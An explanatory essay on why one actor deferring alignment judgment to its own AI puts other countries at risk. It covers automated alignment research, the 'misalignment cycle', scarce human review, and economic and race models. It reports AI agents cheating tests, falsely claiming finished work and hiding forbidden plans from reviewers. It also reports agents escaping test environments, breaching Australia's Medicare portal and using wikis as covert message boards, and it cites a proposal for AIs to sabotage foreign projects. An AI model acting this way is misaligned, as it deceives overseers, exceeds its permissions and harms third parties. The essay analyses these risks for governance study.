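# The risk to other countries when one developer or state trusts its own AI on alignment

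## What it means to defer alignment judgment to an AI, and what a risk externality is

Companies that build advanced AI systems now use those systems to build the next ones. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, write code, run experiments and check one another's work. If this continues, a company or government may eventually let its own AI decide whether a more capable successor is safe to train and use. The people who make that choice will live in a handful of countries. If the AI gets the decision wrong, the damage could reach people everywhere else, who had no part in the choice and received no compensation for the risk.

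One argument is that this gives people in other countries a claim to a say. It combines a technical worry about AI with the older question in economics and ethics of when one party may put another at risk, and it uses terms from both.

### Alignment and alignment judgments

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. "Alignment" also refers to the work of getting it to do so. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say the problem is unsolved because no company has a clear method for training models that behave this way, and that company leaders admit this. Tests don't reliably show whether a model is aligned, because some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour for its duration. Standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models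 from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

An alignment judgment is the decision that an AI is aligned enough for its developer to train it further, give it power or use it to build its successor. Somebody has to make that decision on incomplete evidence.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) puts the evidence for such a judgment into a precise form. The paper models AI development as a sequence of agents, numbered from 0, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on aligning Agent N+1, and the agents' share of the research grows with each generation. The work ends in an "overall safety assessment", which is an estimate of

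P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

The estimate is the probability, given everything the researchers and agents found, that the next AI is not scheming, which means hiding its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The estimate should be calibrated, so that about 95% of the agents given a 95% rating turn out not to be scheming. The plan requires that Agent 0 is not scheming. It also rests on the hope that each jump in capability is small enough for the current agent to do the alignment work on the next.

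Someone also has to decide how high the estimated probability of alignment must be before the developer goes ahead. A company in a race may accept a probability that a bystander would consider too low. Humans could make this decision themselves and leave only the estimate to the AI, but that would protect them very little if they couldn't tell whether the estimate was any good.

### Two accounts of deferral

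Deferral means letting an AI make alignment judgments that humans no longer check effectively. Many writers call it "deference" or "handoff".

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats deferral as a strategy that a developer might adopt on purpose. In this account, a developer defers when AIs do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, make the strategic decisions, and manage risks from outside the project, including rival AI projects, foreign adversaries and terrorists. Deferral is full when the developer trusts the AI with everything and can no longer contain it, so that a seriously misaligned AI would cause serious trouble. Both conditions come in degrees. A developer might defer on work whose results are hard to check and keep people on the rest, and the post's author thinks such task-by-task deferral will matter well before anyone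 defers fully.

The author thinks that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be much better, but that a developer without that time probably has no better option. Deference might work if there is a "Basin of Good Deference", in which first AIs that are aligned and wise enough make their successors more so, and early flaws shrink over the generations. The author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, much less sure how hard it is to reach, and optimistic about the odds of success after a good start.

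Even if everything goes well, it matters to people abroad who can correct the AIs. The AIs are supposed to remain open to correction by "some group of humans" or a structure that humans run, and the post's example of such a structure is a part of the US government.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a more gradual process, in which companies hand over three kinds of work to AI agents. The first is execution, which means writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the reward signal that shapes a model's behaviour. Next is review, which means monitoring other agents and checking the quality of their output. The last is decision-making, which means setting the direction of research and authorizing steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or loosening oversight. Handoff is complete once AI agents develop their own successors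 with no human directing, executing, reviewing or authorizing anything. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents build misaligned successors.

The pressure to defer to an AI comes from an ordinary desire to save time. Once agents do most of the work, the human steps become the slowest stage and limit the speed of the whole process. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. A company that fears its rivals has a clear reason to reduce that wait.

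The two accounts are compatible because Redwood Research describes where a developer might end up, and Pistillo and colleagues describe how it could get there without ever choosing to. A manager can keep signing every approval long after anyone has stopped checking the basis for it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which people chose the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour 86% of the time. Although this was only one trial, and the participants were not approving the release of an AI model, it is a good reason to define deferral by whether humans check effectively rather than by who signs.

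### How far deferral had gone by late 2026

Developers had delegated execution to AI more than any other kind of work. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is a level on a scale of automation developed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that an AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's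 research and development was at AL3 or above in August 2026, and none of it was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, devise a solution, and build, test and deploy it by itself.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Anthropic therefore used Claude to measure its own reliance on Claude, which doesn't make the figure wrong, but outsiders can't easily confirm it.

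The figures on human review are the starkest, and they need the most care. Pistillo and colleagues put the share of agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. This is their own inference from what the companies disclose. For OpenAI they arrive at somewhere between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions. For Anthropic the arithmetic goes as follows:

- AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week.
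- That is one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts in total.
- People review about 50 of them, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%.

The published "less than 0.01%" is therefore cautious, but it covers only safety review. Engineers also read code before they merge it, and by June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A tiny share is not necessarily alarming if the AI monitors pick the right 50 transcripts. It is hard to know whether they do, because Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the last stages of the process, in which AI summarises the flagged transcripts and people review what remains, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

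Decision-making had changed least. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still made the consequential go/no-go decisions. The opening summary of the Apollo report takes the jump to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, but the detailed sections don't support that. A human still supervises and approves the output of a task that Claude "leads", and the report itself says that people make the go/no-go decisions.

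Full deferral had not happened by late 2026. But the humans who made alignment judgments relied on AI for much of their evidence, because AI agents helped generate the tests for new models and filter, summarise and analyse the results.

Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves, and outside checks have been limited. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risks of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remained in control, but saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It also estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times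 their earlier rate since October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

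### Externalities, and harm as against risk of harm

In economics, an externality is an effect of a decision on people whose gains or losses the decision-maker does not have to count. Suppose a man burns leaves in his garden to save a trip to the dump, and the smoke drifts onto his neighbour's washing, so she has to wash it again. He will probably light more fires than he would if he had to redo the laundry himself.

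The fire also throws sparks. Suppose each bonfire has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting the neighbour's roof alight, and a new roof costs $50,000. The expected loss, which is the chance multiplied by the size of the loss, is $50 per bonfire. If the trip to the dump would have cost him $10, he gains from the fire even though the two households together are worse off. This is a risk externality, a chance of harm that a decision places on people whose losses the decision-maker does not have to count.

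The words "have to" matter because the externality can exist even if the man is fond of his neighbour and stands by with a hose, just as it can if an AI developer sincerely cares about strangers. It remains unless a price, a law, a liability, a vote or something else outside his own goodwill obliges him to weigh her losses alongside his own. However careful he is, any remaining risk of fire still falls partly on her.

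The size of the externality depends on how much deferring adds to the background risk. Background risk is the chance of catastrophe that would remain if the actor did not defer, for instance because a rival's AI might cause one. Redwood Research wants the trusted AIs to suppress such outside dangers, so a deferral that went well could leave people in other countries safer than before.

The neighbour has different grounds for complaint about the smoke and the sparks from the man's fire. The smoke dirties her washing, and she can ask him to pay for cleaning it. The sparks leave her roof undamaged on most days. Perhaps she has no complaint on those days, or perhaps she does, because she would have paid to avoid the danger or because he risked her house without asking. Whichever view is right, an objection to the risk has to make sense before anyone knows whether a roof will burn, and everyone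 within range of the sparks can make it, including those whose roofs never do.

Deferring alignment judgment to an AI mostly exposes other countries to a risk of harm. AI agents did cause actual harm during 2026 by breaking into outside organisations' systems, but the main worry is a catastrophe that may never happen. If the AI judges correctly, people abroad may never learn that they were in danger.

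### The argument

Call the developer or state that defers the deferring actor, and call the people and states exposed to the result, with no part in the decision, outsiders. The argument then runs:

1. The AI's alignment judgment may be wrong, and humans who no longer check it effectively may not notice in time.
2. If it is wrong, the harm would cross borders. At worst there would be a loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer direct or stop an AI system, for a time or for good.
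3. The deferring actor does not count all of this possible harm when it decides.
4. Outsiders have not consented to the risk.
5. Outsiders receive no compensation for bearing it.
6. Therefore outsiders have a claim to a say in the decision.

These premises are of different kinds. Evidence can support or undermine the predictions that an AI would misjudge its successor and that the damage would reach other countries. Which harms the deferring actor takes into account is a question about its incentives. It is easy enough to establish that those put at risk have not consented or been compensated, but how much this matters morally is disputed.

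The list also omits the premise that people who bear an uncounted risk, without being asked or compensated, are owed a part in the decision. The all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it, would supply this premise. So would a narrower principle that applied only to grave risks. The conclusion also leaves open what "a say" means, which could be anything from a right to information to a veto.

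People in the deferring actor's own country can make much of the same complaint. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which presumably includes the lives of Americans. But Americans elect a government that can regulate the companies. Pistillo and colleagues observe that the companies take the risks while the public may bear the consequences. They propose a reporting standard that a US government body would write, with most of the reports going to American authorities. A resident of Nairobi or Jakarta has no vote over that body and no right to see what it learns.

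## How one actor's deferral can harm people in other countries

A failed deferral could reach someone in Nairobi or Jakarta through a chain of events, most of which would happen inside one company's computers:

1. A developer relies on an AI that it has wrongly judged to be aligned, or whose judgment is simply poor, to assess or train the next AI.
2. The next AI inherits the fault and is more capable.
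3. The people who check the work don't notice.
4. The AI acts outside the company, over networks that cross borders.
5. People abroad get no warning and have no defence that works.

This particular danger reaches people abroad only if all five steps happen, and the steps aren't independent. A more capable AI is harder to supervise, better at escaping through a network and harder to defend against, so a failure at the start makes the later ones more likely. Multiplying five separate estimates would therefore give too low a figure, such as about 3% (0.5⁵) if each step had an even chance.

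### A misleading assessment without sabotage

A scheming AI could deliberately pass off a misaligned successor as safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents doing alignment research could also convince a developer that a badly misaligned AI was safe even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage anything.

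Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can measure the alignment of a very advanced AI directly, because a developer can't put it in a position to do serious damage and wait to see whether it does any. Researchers measure stand-ins, such as how a model scores on honesty tests, or how well a detection method works on a weaker model that they have deliberately misaligned. Somebody then has to judge how much those results reveal about the advanced AI. The institute's researchers call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed. An agent that learns such tasks from human approval learns to produce work that people approve of, so any remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.

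Even if every study is right, the agents can make mistakes when they combine the results. The paper gives the example of ten studies that each provide evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers initially think the AI is equally likely to be scheming or not, and that each favourable result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the ten results are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If the results depend entirely on whether the theory is right, all ten together provide only as much evidence as one, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability of scheming is about 33%. A developer who wrongly treated the results as independent would underestimate the probability of scheming by a factor of more than 300.

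Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too. The paper gives several reasons to expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to spot:

- Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to share the same blind spots.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Agents make errors that a person wouldn't make, and that a reviewer therefore wouldn't look for. An agent might, for instance, give a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is taking a test for scheming.
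- Solutions for very capable AIs may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Other sciences cope with bad judgment because mistakes eventually show up. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, but being wrong for decades did little harm. A developer who is wrong about alignment may find out only after deploying a misaligned AI, which by then may have harmed people in other countries.

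This is mostly a conceptual argument, and the researchers don't estimate how likely the failure is. They do point to errors in current models, which seem to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The researchers acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they worry about tasks where people can't.

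The chain of events leading to harm would stop here if developers could train agents to make these judgments reliably. One approach is to train agents on related tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over, but this is hard to confirm when nobody can grade their answers on the real task. Another, known as scalable oversight, is to split a judgment into pieces small enough for people to check. Existing versions have no good way to combine the pieces when their uncertainties are correlated.

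### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Some alignment work is much easier to check, and AI agents are already good at it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten well-known problems to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the agents they tested.

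Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes using it to train a small model, and submit the result to a separate program, which scored it on three to five public tests. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

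A model that rose from 40% to 70% on a test would have closed half the gap to a perfect score of 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean across the tests, so an agent scored zero if its model failed to improve on even one of them. The rules also barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. A method failed outright if it made the small model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

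The leading method beat the original model on all ten problems in a further test that the agents never saw. The improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and, for almost every problem, in simulated conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. They worked on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

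A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to deferral, because a weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on a general index of AI capability, and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, not far below the released version's 72%, using about 2,400 training examples. Two published training methods for other models used about 300,000 and over 1.4 million.

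This resembles the step from Agent N to Agent N+1 that the plan for automated alignment depends on, but it was an easy version of that step. The two models were almost equally capable, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. The audit covered only the ten known problems.

The agents were also caught cheating 39 times in 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases an agent re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. However, the model that confirmed each suspected case, Claude Opus 4.8, was reviewing copies of itself. It may have missed the same things the agents would miss, so the true figure could be higher.

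Chen and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the institute's argument. They chose these problems partly because established tests can be used to check whether a fix works, without open-ended judgment. They also point out that a new or rare failure has no test, so the agents have nothing to improve against. Some failures may appear only over days of work and would be slow to study, so alignment could fall behind capability.

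The two papers are therefore compatible, but it is still unclear how much of an alignment judgment resembles the ten problems. Someone deciding whether to give a new AI power needs to know about faults that nobody has listed yet, and the study offers little evidence on those. It does make limited delegation look reasonable, with agents fixing known faults while people decide what counts as a fault and how to test for it.

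### Whether the fault grows or shrinks

Pistillo and colleagues describe two ways in which a misaligned AI that its developer trusts could pass the fault on to its successor. It could influence the training so that the successor is misaligned too, or it could sabotage the tests that would have revealed the problem. The developer would then put the successor to work on the next generation, and this "misalignment cycle" would repeat with a more capable AI each time. They think the danger could begin before research is fully automated, because agents already do so much of the work. They quote METR's finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly have the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without its developer's permission.

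The "Basin of Good Deference" that Redwood Research hopes for is the same loop running in the other direction, so that faults shrink with each generation. In a toy model where each generation passes on k times the fault it started with, the fault after n generations is kⁿ times its original size. After ten generations, about a tenth of the fault is left if k is 0.8, but it is about six times as large if k is 1.2. Nobody knows what k is, or whether a single number could describe the process. Even a fault that stays the same size (k = 1) becomes more dangerous, because a more capable AI can do more damage with it.

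The Redwood post roughly estimates the chance that the first AIs manage the risks successfully at ">90%?" (the question mark is in the original), provided they are good enough and have a small or moderate lead over outside threats, such as a month. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as "good enough". The post mostly assumes that someone has separately dealt with scheming and with models that behave differently when they recognise a test, although it treats scheming as a large part of the difficulty. Being good enough also requires sound judgment on questions where feedback is poor or absent, a skill that the institute's researchers think nobody yet knows how to train reliably. One can accept both arguments and conclude that the basin exists but that a developer would struggle to know whether its own AI was in it.

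Staying in the basin also takes effort. The Redwood post says the extra work on alignment and good judgment might be negligible, or might be ten times as large as the work of making AIs more capable. With rivals close behind, the AIs may not have time to do it. The post also accepts that pushing capabilities beyond the point where anyone can be confident of alignment might sometimes reduce the overall risk. If the AIs did this, they would be accepting a danger on behalf of people in every country.

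People in other countries could be harmed even if the AIs stayed aligned. According to the post, trusted AIs could gain time for safety work by "coordinating with or sabotaging foreign adversaries". An AI that sabotaged another country's projects might be doing exactly what its developers intended, and might even be preventing something worse, but people in that country would have good reason to object.

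The cycle would break if a government, an outside evaluator or people inside the company with enough time and access checked the successor independently. A different AI model could also help if it didn't share the first one's blind spots. Redwood recommends deferring only to AIs that are just capable enough for the job, since these are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.

### Human checks that come too late

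People could still catch the fault before it did any damage. They now review a few of the cases that AI monitors flag, and this can be quick. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, one of its agents got round its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. It took another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Even this fairly successful response left the agent free to act for more than two and a half hours, and agents work much faster than people.

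A bigger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At their usual rate of about 50 transcripts a week, Anthropic's staff would need 100 weeks to review 5,000 flags. They could presumably speed up in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt this would be enough in a severe one. Faster research would make matters worse by leaving people less time to notice anything. Some researchers expect fully automated AI development to fit several years of progress into one.

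Review also becomes harder as the agents' work becomes more abstract. A reviewer can check whether code does what someone requested, but may not know its purpose if the agents also chose the goal. Agents authorized to approve releases could also approve an AI that proper tests would have shown to be misaligned.

Companies could at least measure how well their human reviewers catch flaws. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images and records how many they spot. Pistillo and colleagues similarly suggest planting deliberate flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They know of no company that has published such a test of its human reviewers. They also suggest that companies list the decisions that only a person may authorise, and report any that an AI made anyway.

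### How AI agents reached outside systems in 2026

A misaligned AI could reach other countries as a product if its developer wrongly concluded that it was safe and sold it there. It could also act over the internet from inside the developer's own systems, before any release. AI agents did this several times in 2026.

The clearest cross-border case was in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI had asked the model to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, the model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent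 hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

The Australian government took a long time to hear about it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent breaches the portal |
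| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | Australian cybersecurity staff notice the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |
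| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

OpenAI took nearly two months to discover what its own agent had done, and another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that during those four weeks Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, travelled to California and met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman may not have known about the breach then. OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to establish the facts first. Australia caused some of the delay itself, since the news took nine days to get from the inbox that received it to the prime minister's office.

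Australia might never have discovered the June breach by itself. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old records after a more conspicuous incident in July. Its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* recounts.

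Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI then admitted that its agents had been using wiki sites as message boards and that it hadn't made this public.

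Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure of three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity tests, a report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Meta's admission that its AI had hacked another company. They don't say which countries the victims were in, so these cases are better evidence that the problem is widespread than that it crosses borders. OpenAI's notifications are better evidence that it crosses borders, because by October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

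The incidents are good evidence that AI work inside a company can reach foreign systems and that the affected state may learn of it late. They provide very little evidence about misjudged successors or the misalignment cycle. No company had fully deferred to an AI in these cases, and the Medicare agent was carrying out a research task that OpenAI had given it. All the incidents were contained. Pistillo and colleagues classify them as "bounded" loss of control, their term for events that could cause great damage but that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. That label seems too strong for the Medicare breach, whose effects ministers described as minor.

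But that breach went unnoticed for weeks even though the agent was apparently just trying to look something up. An AI that had been through several rounds of the misalignment cycle would be more capable and might try to stay hidden.

Better isolation of AI systems during training and testing could stop an agent from reaching anyone else's computers. OpenAI told the inquiry that it now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The company said this allowed it to tell the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours. Companies can evidently give quick warnings, but they were still free to decide whether to do so.

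Stronger defences abroad would also help. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Kwon suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites. But the people at risk would then be paying for protection against someone else's AI. That protection may also not be enough, because a country without advanced AI of its own could find it very hard to keep out an AI far more capable than the agents of 2026.

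### What Australia found and what redress it received

The known extent of the breaches grew as Australia investigated. When the government announced the Medicare breach, Marles said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, some of it not public.

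On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned from its own agencies. It plans to set up an AI safety regulator, require companies to report breaches and have independent assessors test AI models. It will also consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their AI. The legislation is due to go to parliament in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government has not published the full review, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, cited national security as the reason.

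These measures are aimed at future breaches. For the June breach, Australia received an apology from Kwon, a promise of faster warnings and a local OpenAI taskforce on managing the risks of more capable AI. Nobody had announced any compensation or penalty by late November. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles had said in September that the breach raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. But the federal police said that nobody had formally reported a crime, that they had not opened a criminal investigation, and that they saw no need for further action at that stage. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

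Australia was also better placed to complain than most of the other organisations that OpenAI notified. Its prime minister could raise the matter with Altman in person, and its parliament could get a senior executive to fly to Sydney and apologise, although Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

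## How much of the risk the deciding actor leaves out of account

By late November 2026 OpenAI had paid neither a fine nor compensation for the Medicare breach. A company in that position still has reasons to be careful, including its reputation, but most of the damage from a worse failure would never appear in its accounts. A state would count more of the damage because it answers to its own citizens, but it doesn't answer to people in other countries. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much this could distort the decision to defer.

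### A model of the decision

Suppose deferral brings the world a benefit B and raises the chance of a catastrophe by d. The catastrophe would cost the world L, in the same units as B. The added chance d is the risk with deferral minus the background risk, so if the chance of catastrophe is 12% with deferral and 9% without it, d is 3%. The world as a whole gains only if

B > d × L.

The deferring actor gets a share b of the benefit and bears a share s of the loss. If it looks only at its own position, it defers whenever

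bB > d × sL.

The world should therefore accept an added risk of up to B/L, while the actor will accept up to (b/s) × (B/L). The distortion depends only on b/s, the actor's share of the benefit divided by its share of the loss. An actor that got 5% of the benefit and bore 5% of the loss would choose as the world would, because it would ignore 95% of both.

Take some purely illustrative numbers: B = 20, L = 1,000, b = 0.4 and s = 0.05. The world should accept an added risk of at most 20/1,000, or 2%. The ratio b/s is 8, so the actor will accept up to 16%. At an added risk of 10%, the actor comes out slightly ahead and everyone else loses heavily:

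| | Share of benefit | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring actor | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Everyone else | 12 | 95 | −83 |
| World | 20 | 100 | −80 |

The value of s is close to the United States' share of the world's population, a little over 4%, so it is reasonable for a US government facing a catastrophe that would affect people everywhere equally. The other three numbers are made up. A company might get less of the benefit than a state, but it would also bear much less of the loss, because it can go bankrupt. With b = 0.05 and s = 0.001, the ratio is 50 and the company would accept any risk. Liability for harm abroad would raise s if claimants could collect the damages.

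The outsiders get 12 of the benefit and bear 950 of the loss, so they should accept an added risk of at most about 1.3%, compared with 2% for the world as a whole. If the added risk is between those limits, deferral would be good for the world on balance but bad for the outsiders as a group.

The model is crude in at least two ways. It counts the benefit even if the catastrophe happens. If the catastrophe would destroy the benefit, and there is no background risk, the world's limit stays just under 2% but the actor's falls to about 14%. The model also assumes that the actor is completely selfish, which matters more. If the actor cared about outsiders' gains and losses a tenth as much as its own, it would accept a risk of up to about 6%, which is much closer to the world's limit but still three times as high.

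### When the decision-makers would die too

A misaligned AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who had trusted it. It seems odd to call this an externality, since a chief executive in San Francisco would die just as a farmer in Kenya would. If the two also stood to gain the same amount and felt the same about risk, the executive would make the same choice as the farmer.

The people deciding and everyone else probably differ in both how much they stand to gain and how much risk they will accept. In the example, 5% of the world's people get 40% of the benefit, so the average insider gains nearly 13 times as much as the average outsider. The people making the decision might gain far more than that, in money, power or fame. They may also tolerate more risk, since people who build a technology they think could kill everyone are presumably willing to accept a larger chance of death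 for the same gain than most people are. Because of these differences, the deciders would still leave out part of the risk to others, even though an extinction would kill them too.

The decision-makers' own stake is still very large. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value an American life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Across about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. Even a US government that gave no weight to foreigners should therefore accept a 1% risk of extinction only for a benefit worth at least $34 trillion.

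Jones then asks how much a purely selfish population should spend on reducing the risk. In his baseline case, the risk over the next decade is 1%, spending can remove up to half of it, and the population should spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Nobody knows how effective such spending would be, so he also ran the model with a wide range of assumptions, and the average was over 8%. He concludes that "we" are very likely spending too little even on selfish grounds. If he is right, leaving out foreigners explains only some of the recklessness, because decision-makers are also giving too little weight to the danger to themselves and their own citizens.

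Decision-makers would have less reason to be careful about a catastrophe they expected to survive. If an AI brought down hospitals and power grids mainly in countries with weak defences, s could be close to zero.

### How a race cancels a shared risk

Competition can stop even the fear of one's own death from deterring an actor. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do all the mental work that humans can. In the model, a failure hurts both countries equally, whichever of them caused it. Tan distinguishes this from an ordinary externality, in which all the harm falls on a third party.

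Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying the AI, q the probability that it is aligned, and C what each country loses if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Going first: qV − (1 − q)C − I
- Going second: −(1 − q)C

The expected loss, (1 − q)C, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. The country therefore prefers to go first whenever V is more than I/q. With illustrative values of q = 0.9, I = 10 and C = 1,000, it would race for any prize above about 11.

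A country that compared deployment with nobody deploying would need a prize of about 122 to cover the expected loss. Tan calls the range between 11 and 122 the "suicide region", because countries there race to deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off. A planner acting for both countries would count both their losses and wait for a prize of about 233. If the catastrophe became twice as bad, the planner's threshold would rise to about 456, but the countries would still race for any prize above 11.

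Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that holds back from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In the AI race, a country that holds back is still exposed to an accident caused by its rival.

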